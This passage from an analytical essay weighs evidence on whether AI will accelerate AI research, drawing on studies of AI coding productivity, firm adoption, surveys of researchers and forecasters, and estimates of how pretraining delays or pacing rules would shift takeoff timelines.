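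The disagreement is therefore largely about how much of the delay comes from work that AI could learn to do. Software is the best place to look for an answer, because programmers adopted AI early and keep records of nearly everything they produce.

### Where programmers' gains went

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared people who started using an AI tool with similarly active developers from a year earlier, then added up the effects of three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as people type; interactive agents, which write code alongside them; and autonomous agents, which complete a task alone.

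| Stage of production | Output with all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of the level without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for a project) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Part of the gap comes from how Demirer and colleagues counted. Autonomous agents couldn't publish releases, so the last row excludes them. Excluding agents, commits rose by about 140%. AI also tends to write wordier code, which probably accounts for much of the drop between the first two rows. A team that publishes once a month could also put twice as many features into each release without releasing more often.

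Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to the later stages, where people still have to review changes, test the product and decide when to publish it. Some of this is mechanical work that AI does badly, as Demirer explains in Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

They estimate an elasticity of substitution of about 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort the next stage needs. This is a different elasticity from the one between research labour and compute, but a value below 1 limits the gain here too. They fitted it to the results for autocomplete, which only helps people write code. With their values, an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%.

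Interactive agents raised releases by 20%. They also raised the numbers of files, commits and pull requests by about three times as much as the formula predicts. Demirer and colleagues infer that these agents also help with the later stages. The model is highly simplified, but the comparison suggests that within about three years AI took over some of the work that had limited the gains from autocomplete. Most of the gain in coding still didn't reach the finished product.

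Users took up even less of the extra output. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 a month by April 2026, but each month's new apps attracted no more use in their first three months than earlier ones had. The number of new Android apps and Chrome extensions also grew, but their total downloads did not. More programming can't give people more time to try new apps, though Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether limited attention or poor app quality explains the result.

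They conclude that people did not find apps that suited them better, because the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86% during 2025. That conclusion goes too far. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, a third more apps would still get at least ten ratings.

### What happened to code review

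He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, examined one of these later stages inside a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, so the company reached its goal in the tenth month.

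AI raised output by an estimated factor of 1.5 to 2.1. The range is wide because part of the increase occurred at the same time for everyone, whether or not they used AI, and the data don't show what caused that part.

Total pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. The company responded mostly by having AI review the code.

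| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI reviewed it | 19% | 84% |
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person left written comments | 39% | 21% |

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, a rough sign of mistakes, did not rise. This supports the reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, because AI relieved much of a human bottleneck within a year. It's weaker evidence that AI reviewed the code well, because poor design can take years to cause trouble and a team won't reverse a mistake nobody has noticed. The study by He and colleagues also measured the number of changes people made rather than their value to customers.

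Skills and old systems both seem to have limited the gain. The heaviest quarter of AI users made about three times as many pull requests as before, while light users gained nothing. This difference may instead reflect productive people using AI more. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022. In older projects the estimate was 12%, which He and colleagues couldn't distinguish from zero. This is a modern version of the compatibility problem, which matters because many large companies run on old code.

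The two studies disagree about why the gains grew over time. He and colleagues found that developers gained more as they accumulated experience with AI, and that new models brought no clear extra gain to AI users. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted the coding agent Claude Code within three weeks of its release, and found that their output jumped when Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5. The finding by Demirer and colleagues seems more reliable, because few developers at the company He and colleagues studied still worked without AI by the time the new models came out, which left only a small comparison group. If better models can raise output without much more practice, the learning step may be shorter than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

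### Firms' adoption and national productivity

Most firms use AI far less than that company does. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues find that adoption is growing rapidly but that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. Estimates depend heavily on how a survey defines use. The Federal Reserve (2026) cites a review of 16 surveys whose estimates of the rate of AI use at work in mid-2024 ranged from 5% to 40%.

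*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 750 executives in which more than half of firms had invested in AI, though many smaller ones were only starting. A firm can invest in AI without changing how most of its staff work, so this finding is compatible with light use.

According to the Chinese-language article *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?* (Feng, 2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, sorts firms into three groups. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use AI and have gained a lot. Most haven't adopted it on a large scale. The rest are less productive for now because they hired people to work out how to use AI but haven't yet increased their output. Furman expects these firms to recover, so he is optimistic about the longer run. He predicts annual productivity growth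 will rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

In July, Furman thought that AI might have added about half a percentage point in total to American productivity since 2019. Productivity grew by about 14% over that period (2.1% a year), so AI would account for roughly a thirtieth of the growth. In November, Furman (2026) still called the signs of an effect "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*.

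He also used a Federal Reserve model of the economy to calculate that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. The effect is small mainly because companies import most of the equipment. These figures measure the extra spending that AI has caused, and would be much the same if nobody had found a good use for the data centres.

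Other economists are at least as cautious. Carollo and colleagues think the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the apparent boom disappears after adjusting for the business cycle. But large gains at a tenth of firms would be hard to see in national figures, just as gains from computers were during the productivity paradox of the 1980s.

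### Capability ahead of economic effect

AI's abilities have improved much faster than these figures suggest. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that gives AI agents real, paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

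AI's success rate rose sixteenfold in about a year with little sign of it in productivity, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But national statistics could not yet reflect a model that came out in November. An agent that usually fails may also save its users nothing. Suppose a professional charges $1,000 for a project, an attempt by AI costs $50, and checking the result costs $100. If the AI succeeds 2.5% of the time, trying it first costs $1,125 on average, because the client nearly always has to pay the professional as well. If it succeeds 41.3% of the time, the average cost falls to $737.

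With these prices, AI saves money only if it succeeds on more than 15% of projects. A client would have been right to ignore the best agent of October 2025, so some apparently slow adoption may have been good judgement. Use could rise suddenly once models pass that threshold. Even then, the client would have to decide what to commission and fit the result into the rest of the business, which the index doesn't test.

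### How slow use could slow AI research

Narayanan and Kapoor refer to outside limits on both building and deploying AI, but their examples are mostly about deployment. Slow adoption elsewhere doesn't stop AI companies from using their own models, so a software feedback loop could run inside a few of them while most firms barely used AI. The AI companies would still depend on the wider economy for money, user feedback and permission to build.

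Money is the most important of these. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that capital spending by five large technology companies will probably exceed their combined operating cash flow this year for the first time. The outside investors who make up the difference could withdraw if customers were slow to pay. Feng reports that the seven largest American technology companies lost about $800 billion in market value in one day in July, as investors worried that spending on technology was out of control.

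AI companies' revenue can grow well before their customers' productivity does. At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer to $856 in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. At that rate, a firm with 500 developers would pay about $5 million a year. Carollo and colleagues find that the companies that make AI models have grown extremely fast. Customers may keep paying for a few years because they expect larger gains later, but presumably not indefinitely.

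A loss of funding would first reduce purchases of new chips, which a software intelligence explosion doesn't need. It could still slow research that runs on existing chips if a company had to use more of them to serve paying customers, or could no longer afford the ones it rents. A lack of revenue is therefore unlikely to limit an explosion that lasts a few months, but it could easily limit one that lasts several years.

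AI companies learn from customers where their models fail, but this feedback matters less for AI research than for fields such as farming and medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how OpenAI engineers work with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalised advice about pesticides. A company can't get such feedback in its own offices, so slow adoption will probably delay improvements in fields like farming and medicine.

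However, the company's own staff can provide much of the feedback for AI research, and programmers elsewhere provide more. By early 2026, Claude Code had signed or written more than 5% of all public commits on GitHub. Slow adoption in other industries would hold back AI research only if models needed to learn skills there that they couldn't learn from programming and research.

Companies also need permission to build data centres, power lines and chip factories, which could be harder to get if the benefits of AI arrive slowly. Carollo and colleagues report that demand from data centres has raised the price of memory chips, and that price rises linked to AI have been large enough to increase overall inflation. People who pay higher prices before they see much benefit may be less willing to accept a data centre nearby. This link is speculative, because people object to data centres for many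 other reasons. Refusals would have little effect on research that uses existing chips, but they could stop the slower feedback loop in which AI and robots build more chip factories.

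## Judgements of researchers and forecasters

No company has yet handed all its research to AI, so nobody can measure how much that would speed up the work. A few small studies have asked researchers to guess.

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. In the scenario, the copies run on additional chips, and compute for training and experiments keeps growing at its usual rate. Most said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. One said experiments already had to wait for chips.

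They still expected faster progress. The table converts their answers into multiples of the normal pace.

| Researcher | Shorter period | Longer period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times (3 years of normal progress) | 3 times (30 years) |
| 2 | 3.3 times (5 years) | no estimate |
| 3 | no estimate | 20 times (60 years) |
| 4 | 10 times (3 years) | about 3 times (10 years) |
| 5 | 3 times (3 years) | 5 to 10 times (10 years) |

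Researchers 1 and 5 expected the speed-up to grow over time, while researcher 4 expected it to shrink. They also disagreed about the size of the initial speed-up.

*Takeoff Forecast* (2025), a companion to the AI 2027 scenario, reports that the typical answer was about fivefold. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this to about tenfold for algorithms alone, because about half of recent progress came from growth in training compute. The CES formula also gives a tenfold speed-up if the copies count as 900 times the labour, the inputs have equal weight and ρ is −0.2, the bottom of Davidson's preferred range. But the same five people estimated the gain from each way of saving compute, such as avoiding bugs, and those gains multiply to about 14 rather than five. The interviewers asked how to get around each bottleneck, which may have raised the estimates.

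### Better researchers and fewer chips

Kokotajlo and Lifland ran the survey behind the sixfold figure that Davidson cites. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how fast a company would do research if all its staff were as good as its best employee, compared with one staffed entirely by median employees. The median guess was 6.25 times as fast. Real companies already have some excellent researchers, so Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated a speedup of about 2.5 times over today's staff.

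Better choice of experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25, which supports the argument that able researchers can get more out of the same chips. However, even a random sample of eight would give only about 93% confidence that the true median lay between the second-lowest and second-highest answers, and a group of friends is less reliable than a random sample.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite informal polls about compute. The median guesses of six AI safety researchers were that they would work 1.18 times as fast with ten times the compute and 0.6 times as fast with a tenth of it. In the CES formula, those two answers imply that σ is about 0.63, so labour and compute are complements. But the answers also imply a weight on compute of only 0.12, which puts the ceiling on research speed at about 38 times today's pace.

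Researchers at leading companies probably depend more on compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that with a tenth of the compute, these researchers would work at 40% of their present speed. If ten times the compute also doubled their speed, which is the top of the range from a Twitter poll, the ceiling would be nearly 300. These estimates are too rough to show where the ceiling is.

Kokotajlo and Lifland used survey answers to forecast the effect of AI researchers that are as good as the best human researchers, 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. Two methods based on surveys suggested that algorithms would improve about 25 times as fast. A third method, which multiplied their own guesses about separate gains, suggested 417 times as fast. They chose 25 because 417 "feels too high", and they acknowledge that their forecast relies heavily on intuition.

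### Engineering, ideas and insiders' interests

In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities all expected automated engineering to drive any acceleration over the next five years. Two thought AI agents would be able to turn plain-language descriptions into working experiments within that time. Two others expected only modest help, and one called a 20–50% rise in productivity an extremely optimistic upper bound. In 2026, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering on two research projects, so the optimists were right about engineering well before the five years were up.

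In the interviews, one researcher also raised a difficulty that would remain, asking Owen how anyone would know whether a failed test meant that the idea was bad or that the agent had made a mistake. Fable 5.1 had this problem two years later, when it gave up on a training method known to work.

In a larger set of interviews, opinions varied with employer. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. The interviews were open-ended, so people who didn't mention compute may still have thought it mattered. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was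 telling good ideas from bad ones.

Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers have seen more of the recent progress, but people who already believe in automated research are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies can attract investors by exaggerating. Academics have an incentive to play down the prospect. One participant told Field and colleagues that anyone who raises the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". An insider who names a limit on their own company's progress is more credible than one who predicts a boom, although complaining about scarce compute can also help a company raise money for chips.

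### Forecasters' odds and their record

In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records in general forecasting contests. Participants estimated the probability that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times as fast.

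| Condition | AI forecasting experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats people at open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

METR notes that the groups' forecasts converged, but this was almost entirely because the superforecasters changed theirs. The experts still thought a threefold acceleration unlikely even if AI could outperform people on month-long projects, but more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. This may be because they expected the remaining human work to be the bottleneck, though medians from eight people are too unstable to show this clearly.

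The groups disagreed much more about AI's effects on the rest of the world. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The superforecasters' was below 0.5% for each, partly because they expected physical and technical barriers. The groups still disagreed when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration.

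Forecasters have done fairly well at predicting test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, although the forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 percentage points too low. They have done worse at predicting the pace of research. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, but METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

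Forecasting with models still requires judgement. *AI futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025) reports that changes to the AI Futures Project's model, mainly to how it represents research automation, moved the group's median date for fully automated coding by three to five years. New data changed the group's views less.

### Three forecasts

Cotra starts from the acceleration that METR measured. If AI already lets Anthropic's researchers do a year's work in about a month, better AI should speed them up further, which should bring further improvements sooner. Cotra calculates that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

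Cotra's simple model, with equal weights and a σ of 1, has no ceiling on research speed. The table compares the labour this model requires with that required at a σ of 0.71, which is close to Epoch AI's figure from manufacturing.

| Pace of algorithmic progress, compared with before | Labour needed if σ = 1 | Labour needed if σ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 5 times |
| 3 times | 9 times | 22 times |
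| 5 times | 25 times | about 1,700 times |

The two assumptions give almost the same answer for a doubling of the pace, so observing a doubling can't show which is right. Their answers differ enormously at five times the old pace. Cotra's extrapolation could therefore fit all measurements so far and still fail soon afterwards.

Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expects human judgement to remain the bottleneck. He accepts that AI will become central to building AI, but predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect. An explosion requires AI to keep improving itself, with bigger gains each round and no loss of efficiency. Lambert thinks friction will prevent all three. Agents can optimise a single measure, such as how well a model predicts text, but the best researchers make many improvements work together without damaging the model's other abilities.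 He also expects that adding more agents will produce more repetition.

The experiments on research judgement support Lambert's account of what is difficult for AI, but they don't show that the difficulty will last. His forecast of linear progress looks weaker since METR's report in November. However, the report's main public evidence is an Anthropic index that mostly covers the well-specified tasks Lambert expected AI to do well, so faster progress on it doesn't refute his view of other tasks.

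Ramez Naam, whose argument from computational complexity Gwern answered, now argues from diminishing returns. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback from better AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the simplest version of this loop, a 10% improvement would lead to another of 1–2%, then a much smaller one, for a total of about 11–12.5%. This estimate is less favourable to a software explosion than Davidson's 10–40% chance of one, or Tadepalli's simulations, in which the conditions for one held 49% of the time.

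Naam compares scores on Epoch AI's capability index with METR's time horizons, and also uses data from OpenAI. He argues that despite the impressive figures, returns are diminishing sharply, because companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the pace. But the shape of the curve depends on how capability is measured and which scale is used for resources. Suppose each tenfold increase in resources adds ten points to a model's score and makes the tasks it can complete five times as long. The score then rises ever more slowly when resources are plotted on an ordinary scale, but on a logarithmic scale the same scores form a straight line and task length grows exponentially.

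Scores and task lengths don't directly measure how much useful research a model can do, and Naam calls for better data. Less than six weeks before METR published its estimate, he wrote that there were no signs of acceleration. His estimate of the feedback could still be right, since AI can speed up research at first even if the gains don't sustain themselves.

### What a six-week delay would cost

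In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The two judgements are compatible, because six weeks can matter in a race between companies and still barely change when dangerous capabilities arrive.

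Delaying a training run by 42 days can delay dangerous capabilities so little only if most of the work leading to them continues without the new model. Researchers can keep improving algorithms with the best model they already have, and run experiments on the chips intended for the training run. Pretraining then starts late but with better methods. Researchers mainly lose the extra help the new model would have given. If it would have made research 6% faster, going without it for 42 days would set them back about two and a half days. The estimate therefore holds only if progress is limited by research labour and research compute rather than by the start date of one training run.

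Related estimates for other restrictions are much larger.

| Restriction | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic starts pretraining one model six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| Companies wait 14 days before using each new model for research | 37 days to superintelligence |
| Companies wait 60 days before using each new model for research | 126 days to superintelligence |
| Companies spend at most 15% of compute on capabilities research | about a year to an intelligence explosion |

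The two middle rows come from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, which used the AI Futures Project's model. Waiting causes more delay in their scenarios because it applies to every new model. The last row comes from Larsen and Dean (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, and reflects the importance they give to research compute. These estimates come from one group or its model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

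A forecaster who thought training runs were the bottleneck would predict a delay of about six weeks, 14 to 21 times as long as the AI Futures Project's estimate. If each generation must wait for the previous training run to finish, as in Ord's account of generation time, starting one run six weeks late delays every later model by six weeks, unless the company shortens a later round.

Denain and Wu found that final training runs use a minority of R&D compute, which fits Lifland's view. But some improvements only show their value at large scale, so researchers may learn things from a frontier training run that they can't learn from smaller experiments. The model after the delayed one would be a better test than the delayed model. It should arrive nearly on schedule if research is the bottleneck and about six weeks late if training runs are, though irregular release dates could easily hide the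 difference.
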